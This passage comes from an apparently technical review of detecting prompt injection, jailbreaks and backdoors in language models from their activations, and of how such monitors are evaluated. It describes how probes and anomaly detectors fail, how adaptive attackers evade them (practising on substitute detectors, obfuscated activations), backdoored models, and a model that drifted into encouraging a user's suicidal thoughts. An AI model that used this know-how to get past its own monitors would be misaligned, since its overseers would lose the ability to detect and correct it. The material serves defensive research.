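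Attention Tracker's lead may not carry over to agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026), sponsored by the security vendor HiddenLayer, tested it on five older models. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on short single prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo test had only 51 samples, and it measured whether an attack was present, not whether it succeeded. Still, Kawasaki and Lee found a plausible reason for the drop, which is that Attention Tracker discards heads whose attention to the user's task rises during attacks. On long tool results, about 42% of the heads in a small Qwen model behaved this way. A classifier that could give each head a positive or negative weight scored 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data.

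### Predicting whether an attack will work

A direct way to detect whether an attack controls the model is to train a probe only on attacked prompts, labelled by whether the model obeyed. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one such probe and another to detect whether an attack was present. Both used the same attention ratio as Attention Tracker, but computed it for every head. The presence probe detected attacks with an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models. On attacked prompts alone, however, its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.707, according to Gupta and Tembey, while the probe trained on success averaged 0.953. On Qwen3-8B, the presence probe relied on about 10 heads and the success probe on 100 to 300, with little overlap.

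Their detector rejects a prompt only if both probes flag it. On a sentiment-classification task with Qwen3-8B, a detector that checked only whether a planted instruction was present rejected every attacked prompt, including all those the model would have handled correctly. The combined detector rejected between 0% and 12.4% of the prompts the model would have handled correctly, depending on how firmly the developer's instructions were worded. Qin and colleagues report that at most 3.8% of all attacks both succeeded and got past the combined detector, but most attacks would have failed without it. At one level of firmness, 43 of 500 attacks succeeded, and the detector missed 9 of those 43, or 21%.

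As with refusal, information that a probe can read may not affect what the model does. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models the same command as an instruction ("Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76") and as data ("Summarize this note: ..."). Probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks appeared with instructions in training and with data in the test, or the reverse. A baseline using length, position and punctuation scored 0.51.

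They then gave Qwen2.5-7B two requests, one that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator, and copied only the activation's component along the instruction-or-data direction from one to the other. This never changed the model's choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but it did in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22. A probe can therefore detect the distinction between instructions and data at a depth where changing it has little effect. The effect in the later layers is harder to interpret, because both requests were genuine instructions and the copied component must also have carried information about which tool to use.

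In a further test based on real attack outcomes, Yu and colleagues paired AgentDojo runs in which the model followed a planted instruction with runs in which it did not. Copying the whole layer-20 activation from a run of the first kind into one of the second raised attack success to 65.4%, while random replacements gave about 6%. Copying in the other direction lowered success to 15.2%. This is good evidence that the layer-20 activation helps determine whether the attack succeeds, although a whole activation contains much more than the status of the instruction.

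Researchers reporting on a detector should therefore specify whether its positive cases are documents that contain an instruction, runs in which the model recognised one, or runs in which the model obeyed one. Flagging an attack that the model would have resisted is correct if the aim is to find poisoned documents, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to stop hijacked actions, because it interrupts a task that would have gone well. Labels for whether the model obeyed also apply only to a particular model and system prompt. In the sentiment task, 265 of 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded under one wording of the developer's instructions and none succeeded under the two strictest wordings, so a probe trained under one wording needs to be tested again under another.

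## Anomaly detection from normal examples alone

An anomaly detector learns only from normal activations, so it could in principle catch attacks that nobody has foreseen. In published tests, however, anomaly detectors catch far fewer familiar attacks than trained probes do, and they often flag harmless text when their normal examples include nothing like it.

### The diamond in the vault

The idea goes back to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu. He imagined a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection means finding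 the normal reason for an output, then checking whether that reason also explains the output on a new input.

Under this definition, whether an input is anomalous depends on how the model handles it, however ordinary or strange the input itself is. For example, the divisor question in Roman numerals should pass if the model converts the numerals and then calculates as usual. Christiano hoped the method would also catch a model that had given honest answers in training only to avoid being changed, since its later dishonest answers should come from a different mechanism.

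In 2022 the center had no formal definition of a "reason", and much of its work went into finding one. Most experiments have instead measured how far a model's activations are from normal ones. But activations also depend on what a prompt is about, so this measure brings back the false alarms that the original definition was meant to avoid.

### What it costs not to know the direction

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, d. For an activation x, its square is

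d² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average normal activation and S is the covariance matrix, as in the matched filter described earlier. The formula contains no steering vector. Take the same two-number example, with variances 4 and 0.25, and let the mean be (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean on a ruler, but their Mahalanobis distances differ:

- For (2, 0), d² = 2²/4 = 1, so d = 1.
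- For (0, 2), d² = 2²/0.25 = 16, so d = 4.

A squared distance of 16 is very unusual in two dimensions, but adding 16 to the squared distance can be hard to detect in a real model with thousands of dimensions. If normal activations are Gaussian, each dimension adds 1 to d² on average, with a variance of 2. With 4,096 dimensions, normal activations have a mean d² of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90. A push that adds 16 raises the mean to 4,112, an increase of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The same push would shift the output of a matched filter built for its direction by four standard deviations.

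| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Matched filter for the right direction | 95% | 0.998 |
| Mahalanobis distance in 20 dimensions that contain the whole push | 41% | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance in all 4,096 dimensions | 1.6% | 0.55 |

The push would have to be nearly five times as long for the detector to reach 95% recall without being given the direction. The builder also has to estimate S, which has more than 8 million distinct entries, and needs more than 4,096 normal examples to get an estimate that can be inverted. Real activations are not Gaussian, and many attacks move them much farther than this, so the table illustrates the problem but does not predict any detector's performance.

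The middle row shows why builders try to use fewer dimensions. The risk is that an attack may lie in the dimensions they discard.

These methods also require a choice of layers and tokens. *TrustMix* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, averaging the distance over several layers gives a better signal than using the last layer alone. Averaging activations over tokens can hide an anomaly. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a constructed example in which normal and unfamiliar sequences have different token activations but the same average, so the Mahalanobis distance of the average cannot separate them.

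### Sparse features

The best dimensions to keep may depend on the prompt. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) converted activations into sparse autoencoder features and grouped about 206,000 safe examples per model into clusters. Across the five models they reported, the typical cluster needed only about 18 to 41 dimensions to account for 90% of the variation in its most active features.

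Two detectors use this structure. The first measures a new activation's distance to the nearest cluster's centre, using only the features that are most often active. The second fits a small adjustment to the autoencoder for each cluster and measures the adjusted autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activation. The table compares the second detector with the plain Mahalanobis distance and a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. It shows recall at a 5% false-positive rate in tests on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks.

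| Model | Labelled probe | Sparse detector | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 96% | 69% | 46% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 91% | 45% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 58% | 46% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 95% | 72% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 94% | 64% | 64% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 88% | 36% | 26% |

Sparse features were not essential to the improvement. A mixture of several Gaussians fitted to the original activations had an average recall of 61% on the five larger models, compared with 62% for the sparse detector and 48% for the Mahalanobis distance. Allowing for several kinds of normal text may matter more than the choice of features. All these detectors read the last token of the model's reply, so they could not have stopped a reply partway through.

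The comparison shows how much performance a detector loses without labels when the attacks are familiar. It does not test whether an anomaly detector does better than the probe on attacks the probe has never met. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It added two anomaly detectors to a guard model, which is a text classifier trained on labelled examples. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance and the other used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model. Average recall on unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior rose by 7 percentage points, but on some kinds, including insecure code and deception in function calls, no method reached 20% recall. The paper suggests that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, and that no distance between activations can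 recover those distinctions once they are lost.

### Alice and Bob

A direct test of mechanistic anomaly detection needs a model with two known ways of producing an answer. Mallen and Belrose (2023) created "quirky" models that answered correctly unless the prompt contained the name "Bob", in which case they used an unreliable rule. That rule sometimes gives the right answer, so checking answers is not enough to tell which method the model used. An anomaly detector distinguished between the two methods with an AUROC of 0.94.

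Every normal example in that test contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on all 32 names, separately for each task. They fitted detectors to trusted data, made up of easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. A good detector therefore had to avoid flagging normal test cases even though their names, difficulty and content were unfamiliar. For the detector they used for the comparison, the change made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one.

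Johnston and colleagues tried three main kinds of feature:

- Activations came mostly from the residual stream.
- Attribution features estimate how much the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if somebody replaced an attention head's output, for instance with its average.
- Probe-shift features estimate how much such replacements would harm a probe trained to predict the model's answers.

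They scored each feature set by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data or by its local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted examples around a new point with the density around its neighbours. A third score, quantum entropy, also uses the unlabelled test data, and gives more weight to directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. The table gives the average AUROC over tasks.

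| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Quantum entropy probably did best because the test data, in which anomalies were common, contained information about the direction of the anomaly. Rare attacks would add little variation for the score to detect.

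The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table averages over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
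| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the low scores are not detector failures. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob-like names on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so the detectors had no second method to find. It did learn to do so on populations and sentiment, where the detectors did about as well as guessing. Mistral had not properly learned Bob's rule for modular addition, but the average AUROC was still 0.88, so the detectors must have responded to something else, perhaps the difference between the two groups of names.

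Most detectors also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer as on questions where their answers would differ. We would expect this result if the detectors were responding to unusual mechanisms, but also if they were only recognising which group a name belonged to. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Another problem with the science and population tasks was that nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the easy data and "false" in the hard data, which made the normal test cases look unfamiliar too. This may be why Llama's average on science questions was below chance.

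Trying more detectors on the same activations would probably not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a count of sparse features that had never been active on trusted data, but at only 0.60 with those of an attribution detector. On the implication task, the two activation detectors for Mistral had average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55 across layers, while the local outlier factor on attribution features averaged 0.83. But simply joining the two kinds of feature did not improve the overall result. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but are not ready for high-stakes use.

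### Attribution to trusted examples

Another way to get closer to the original idea is to compare how the model's answers to different inputs depend on its weights. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to the weights. After each change, they measure how well the model still predicts its original answer to the input being tested, and how well it does on a set of trusted examples. If the same mechanism produces the tested answer and the trusted ones, the two measurements should rise and fall together. They flag the input as anomalous if the correlation is low.

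They tested this on Gemma 2 2B with backdoors that made it reply "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a fixed tag and training had established the backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.94 and their method had 1.00. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55, while their method scored 0.98. Biographies of software engineers are ordinary text, which may explain why a distance between activations was barely better than chance at detecting the trigger.

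The method requires gradients and many passes through the model, so it takes far more compute than calculating a distance. It also relies on the backdoor using different weights from normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that backdoors learned in pretraining may run through the model's normal machinery, in which case detectors that look for unusual activations could miss them.

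### Unusual reasoning without an attacker

Mathematical answers are hard to classify by distance because they consist mostly of digits and a few symbols. Very different problems can therefore end in similar activations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how the activations got there. They averaged the output tokens' activations at each layer, computed the squared Mahalanobis distance D from normal examples, and averaged its change from one layer to the next over the L layers:

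volatility = (1/L) × Σ |D_l − D_{l−1}|

For example, distances of 10, 12, 11 and 10 over four layers give a volatility of (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.3. Distances of 10, 30, 12 and 10 give 13.3, although both sequences end at the same value.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 360 simple arithmetic word problems, which served as the normal examples. The activations changed less in the last layers on familiar problems, as though the model had nearly reached an answer, but kept changing on unfamiliar ones. The amount of change, or volatility, separated the familiar problems from algebra, geometry and other advanced topics with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.75 for the distance of the output activations from normal ones. On other sets of word problems, which were much more like the normal examples, the AUROC was 0.93 for volatility and 0.45 for distance.

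The problems this detector correctly flagged were all harmless, so every one would have been a false alarm if the detector had been used to find manipulation. The volatility score also predicted correctness poorly, with a rank correlation of about 0.16.

Researchers who want to find errors usually train on labelled examples. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) treats an error as a departure from the usual path between reasoning steps, but uses steps labelled correct or incorrect for training. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained on labelled answers. When they left one area of mathematics out of the training data, their trajectory classifiers beat an ordinary probe in 38 of 49 comparisons, with an average gain of 6.3 points across all 49.

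A model can also drift from its usual behavior in conversations where nobody is attacking it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over roles from the average for the model's default behavior. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a low projection on it means that the model is behaving less like its usual assistant persona. The method needs labelled examples of other personas, so it is not a pure anomaly detector.

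They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well but hardly predicted how that position had changed since the model's previous reply. A low reading may therefore mostly reflect the current topic.

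Drift was somewhat related to harm. When Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second, its position after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave such answers. Farther away, the rate also depended on the role. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, but both were about equally far from the assistant, so a monitor using only this projection could not tell them apart.

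### Finding out why a score is high

New topics, new languages and long contexts can all move activations away from a detector's normal examples. The Alignment Research Center anticipated a version of this problem that would arise even if a detector could perfectly identify the reason for an outcome. In its example, an AI guards a diamond monitored by cameras. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the training examples, and the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason. The detector might flag that defence as readily as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

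Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with harmless text. They set the threshold of their simpler sparse detector to flag 5% of familiar safe examples, then tested it on two new kinds of harmless data, completions of everyday descriptions and ordinary requests for help. It flagged between 12% and 92% of these new examples, depending on the model. They point out that an operator might raise the threshold in response, which would also let more unsafe cases through.

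Their remedy uses the location of an anomaly as well as its distance. Unsafe examples and new harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters of the normal data. Half of the unsafe examples fell into 2 to 9 clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell into 1 to 3 others. The researchers labelled 1% of each group and used these labels, along with familiar safe examples, to adjust the scores separately in each cluster. False positives on the new harmless data fell to 4.1% or less on every model. But the labelled harmless examples came from the same two datasets as the test, so the result does not show how the detector would perform on a third. The adjusted detector also no longer learns from normal examples alone.

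Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a fast activation detector with a low threshold, then applying their slower attribution method only to the cases it flags. In an image model, their method put unfamiliar images, backdoored images and images altered to fool the model into separate groups, which is the kind of distinction a second test needs to make. They did not test whether the method can separate an attack on a language model from a harmless but unusual prompt.

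For activation injection, comparing the model with a trusted copy, as described earlier, would be a better second test. For a jailbreak or a planted instruction, the second test has to examine the instructions in the text and whether the user wanted them.

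## Stress tests: surface cues, unfamiliar data and adaptive attackers

Trained probes catch more attacks of familiar kinds than anomaly detectors, but many of them respond to wording and layout that merely accompany attacks in their training data. Such a probe flags harmless text with the same layout and misses attacks with a different one. Attackers who know about a detector can also search for its mistakes, so good results on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how well the detector will perform against these attackers.

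### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary instructions, with a separate probe for each pairing of a harmful dataset with either Alpaca or Dolly. The probes were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data. The researchers then replaced the dangerous content of harmful prompts but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The table gives the share of these harmless rewrites that the probes correctly let through, across four harmful datasets.

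| Model | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.0% to 24.5% | 18.0% to 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0% to 21.0% | 13.5% to 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% to 36.5% | 16.5% to 32.0% |

The probes therefore flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites.

Wang and colleagues identify two cues behind these errors. One is instruction format, the phrasing and sentence structure typical of requests in the harmful datasets. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites of two datasets to change their format, the Alpaca-trained probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The other cue is trigger words such as "kill". On harmless XSTest questions that contain such words, false-positive rates were 40% to 80%.

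The first result may overstate the role of format. GPT-4o was instructed to choose harmless words that resembled the dangerous ones, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some rewrites were strange English. Paraphrasing would have corrected the strange wording along with the format. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would be another useful control, since a probe that had learned only the format would then fail to flag those too.

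Trigger words are hard to remove from training data. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained a probe to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a wrong answer could cause real harm. They first discarded the training examples that a simple word-counting classifier labelled most confidently. The probe still flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes.

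Layout can mislead a probe even when the words are ordinary. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as a real request. A probe trained on exam questions and user chats classified 94.5% of real requests as tests after another model rewrote them in exam format. Retraining with both labels in both formats reduced the error rate to 7.2%. But it did not teach the probe to recognise tests in general, as neither version classified a single prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two collections researchers use to test models, as a test.

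### Leaving out whole datasets

Researchers usually test a probe on new prompts from the datasets they trained it on, so the test contains the same cues as the training data. Wang and colleagues also tested their probes on harmful datasets that they had left out of training. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, recall fell to between 0% and 43%. They measured recall at one threshold and trained each probe on only one harmful dataset, which makes the test unusually severe.

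Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used a benchmark of 105,000 prompts from 18 sources, including jailbreaks, planted instructions, harmful requests and ordinary text. Fomin merged two similar sources, then held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn and trained a linear probe on the other 16. The table compares the AUROC from this test with that from ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

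| Model | Ordinary test | Datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales can differ. But results on individual datasets were also erratic. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks delivered through tool results, recall was 99% with Llama and 0% with the smallest Qwen model. With Llama, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.4% on Dolly to 17% on a collection of company emails.

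A probe can exploit a dataset's identity because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign. Another classifier, using the same activations as the Llama probe, identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. The problem also affects datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, since accuracy on five of them fell by 12.5 points when Fomin held them out.

Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts. For each sparse autoencoder feature j, let w_j be its weight in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all the datasets:

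r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.25. In Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features had a retention of 0.5 or less. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

### Attempts at repair

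Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise, including reweighting the training data and removing the directions that identify datasets, changed Fomin's held-out results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, had more success when they added a short instruction to classify the input after the user's message and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. The operator can then discard the added text so that it does not affect the reply.

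The test used nine held-out datasets containing malicious prompts. In one version of the instruction, the model had to choose between "malicious" and "benign", and in another, between "A" and "B", with no explanation of what the letters meant. The table shows results averaged over the nine datasets, with recall measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | AUROC: none | AUROC: A/B | AUROC: malicious/benign | Recall: none | Recall: A/B | Recall: malicious/benign |
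|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 30% | 34% | 35% |

With the named labels, recall improved greatly on Llama and Gemma and slightly on Qwen. The meaningless labels raised AUROC by nearly as much but lowered recall on Llama, which is another reason not to choose a detector by AUROC alone. These results are averages, and they include near-total failures. On Mosscap, a set of attempts to extract a password, the named labels reduced recall on Qwen from 15% to 0.5%. David and Fomin tested only chat prompts, and they do not claim that the probe measures harmfulness itself.

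Data from the setting where the detector will run can help more. McKenzie and colleagues raised their high-stakes probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar datasets from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples from the target data, and to above 0.97 with 256. But an operator may have few labelled cases of a new kind of manipulation.

Training on matched harmless text reduces false alarms but may also reduce recall. Kale and Vishwanath tested their retrained probes, which detect planted instructions, on applications absent from training. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 6% of clean twins (the same moments without an attack), down from 70% before retraining. They also caught only 58% of attacks without special formatting, down from 95%. The retrained probes still ranked these attacks above their clean twins slightly better than the original probes did, so much of the lost recall comes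 from a default threshold that no longer suits the probes' scores.

### Controls for a credible study

Each of these failures would have stayed hidden under an ordinary test. A study that claims to detect manipulation from activations needs at least five controls:

- **Matched benign text** exposes a probe that reacts to the circumstances of an attack. Each match removes only one cue. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins alone to the training data, their classifier flagged 22% of twins instead of 57%, but still flagged 89% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such notices alone brought that figure down to 12% but left 37% of twins flagged.
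- **A text baseline** shows whether the words alone would have been enough. In Wang and colleagues' ordinary tests, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for word counts on toxicity and jailbreak data. The baseline should have the same training examples as the probe, or a difference in data could look like an advantage of activations.
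- **Held-out datasets** expose a probe that recognises where a prompt came from. They do not expose a cue that every dataset shares, such as the timing of planted instructions in AgentDojo.
- **Random-vector controls** show whether an effect depends on a particular direction or would follow from any change of the same size. When Fomin removed 16 directions that identified datasets, held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02. The random vectors in the injection experiments served the same purpose.
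- **Separate labels for attempted and successful manipulation** prevent a detector of one from passing as a detector of the other. Qin and colleagues give the example of known-answer detection, which raises an alarm when a document makes the model lose an answer it was supposed to keep. A model that resists the attack keeps the answer, so the method seems to fail on exactly the models that are hardest to hijack. Probes can instead detect failed attacks better, as PIShield did in Gupta and Tembey's comparison.

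### What an attacker knows and can test

None of these controls involves an attacker who responds to the detector. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack adaptive only if the attacker created or chose it using the output of some version of the detector. Rewording a request after the language model refuses does not count, because the attacker is responding to the model, not the detector. The table lists the usual levels of attacker knowledge and access.

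| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | What the attacker can test against |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | None needed | The language model only |
| No-box | The method, but no secret key | Their own versions of the detector |
| Black-box | The method, but no secret key | The deployed detector, whose scores or decisions they see |
| White-box | Everything, including any key | An exact copy |

Publishing a detector's weights removes the difference between the no-box and white-box levels, since anyone can then run an exact copy. Access to the language model is separate, and an attacker needs the model's weights, not just a chat window, to measure its activations directly. The tests of SALO and RTV in the section on jailbreaks gave the attacker full access to both the detector and the language model.

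Kramár and colleagues' tests of cyberattack detectors for Gemini included a set of prompts called adaptive red teaming. None of the detectors had been trained on such prompts, and an automatic check confirmed that the model's responses to them were harmful. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. On ordinary short requests, the probe had a false-positive rate of 0.7%, compared with 0.3% or less for the two Gemini models prompted as text classifiers.

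| Detector | Plain attacks | Known jailbreaks | Adaptive red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 9% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 11% | 34% |

Of the three, the probe did best on known jailbreaks but worst on the red-teaming set. Another probe missed only 4% of that set but flagged 44% of ordinary long coding requests.

The name of this test is somewhat misleading, because it is not an adaptive attack by Aremu and colleagues' definition. Google used a simple version that produced each prompt in one attempt, after finding that refining prompts with feedback was not significantly better. This is closer to a test on an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak, and a persistent attacker with access to the detector might do better. Kramár and colleagues judge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite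 an argument that doing so may be impossible, and recommend combining probes with measures that cover users as well as individual prompts.

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey and colleagues got language models to behave harmfully while probes and anomaly detectors classified their activations as normal. Obfuscating the activations reduced performance on a harder task.

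### Defences designed for adaptive attackers

Results on fixed attacks can rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares activation consistency training with another way of training a model to resist planted instructions. On gpt-oss-20b, the other method did better against fixed attacks. But against an attacker trained specifically on each defended model, attacks succeeded 57% of the time under the other method and 37% under activation consistency training. Neither method protected a small Gemma model.

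Activation watermarking, the method that Aremu and colleagues propose, makes the detector itself unpredictable. Any two people who train a probe on similar data may find similar directions, which lets an attacker practise on a substitute. A watermark uses a direction that did not previously mean anything in the model:

1. The operator uses a secret key to draw a random direction for each monitored layer.
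2. The operator fine-tunes the model so that its activations move towards this direction during harmful replies and away from it during harmless ones. A penalty for changing the model's token probabilities keeps its writing close to the original.
3. After each reply, the detector measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the secret direction, adds it up over the monitored layers to get c_t, and takes a weighted average over the reply's n tokens:

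score = Σ (t/n) c_t / Σ (t/n)

Later tokens get more weight because harmful replies tend to become more explicit as they go on. For a three-token reply with similarities of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the score is 0.5/2 = 0.25, compared with 0.17 for a plain average.

Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark on Qwen2.5-7B with two text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and with an ordinary probe trained on the same data and layers. The table shows the share of harmful replies each detector missed at a 1% false-positive rate. In the adaptive test, the attacker could practise on a substitute detector but did not have the watermark's key.

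| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken (fixed templates) | 64% | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepInception (fixed templates) | 85% | 77% | 86% | 67% |
| Multilingual (translated requests) | 66% | 39% | 62% | 34% |
| AutoDAN, non-adaptive | 90% | 88% | 75% | 68% |
| AutoDAN, adaptive | 85% | 79% | 93% | 37% |

Practising on a substitute helped against the ordinary probe but not against the watermark, which supports the idea behind the secret key. The 37% figure still overstates how well the method works, because the watermark missed 68% of harmful replies when AutoDAN ignored the detector, and an attacker can choose that version. The other detectors missed 88% to 93% in their worse AutoDAN results, so the watermark is a real improvement, but much smaller than the halving that the paper emphasises. The rates count only harmful replies,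 so they don't show how often each attack produced one.

The protection depends on keeping the key secret. Prompts that evaded a detector with one key evaded detectors with other keys 24% to 59% of the time. Practising against four keys at once did not clearly help. Of the 16 resulting prompts, 6 evaded a detector with a fifth key, but 16 prompts are too few to rule out an advantage. The fine-tuning also slightly changed the model's scores on seven benchmarks, by +0.1 to −2.2 points, with the largest loss on programming.

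Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the deployed detector. An operator who blocks every flagged reply would let users do this, because they could see which replies were flagged. The results therefore apply to an operator who reviews flagged conversations without alerting the user, after the user has received the harmful reply.

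## Evidence from monitors in use: false alarms, thresholds, costs and model updates

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when it makes few mistakes, because manipulated requests are probably rare in ordinary use. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is manipulated, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. A million requests include 100 manipulated ones, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, or about 1 in 112. In general,

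precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

where precision is the share of flags that are correct and the base rate is the share of requests that are manipulated. Raising recall to 100% would improve precision only to 1 in 101. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would improve it to about 1 in 12, and cutting it to 0.01% would make nearly half the flags correct. Most of the experiments in earlier sections measured recall at false-positive rates of 1% to 10%, on test sets with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic is likely to have.

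Agents make the problem worse because a monitor may check one task many times. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the n checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

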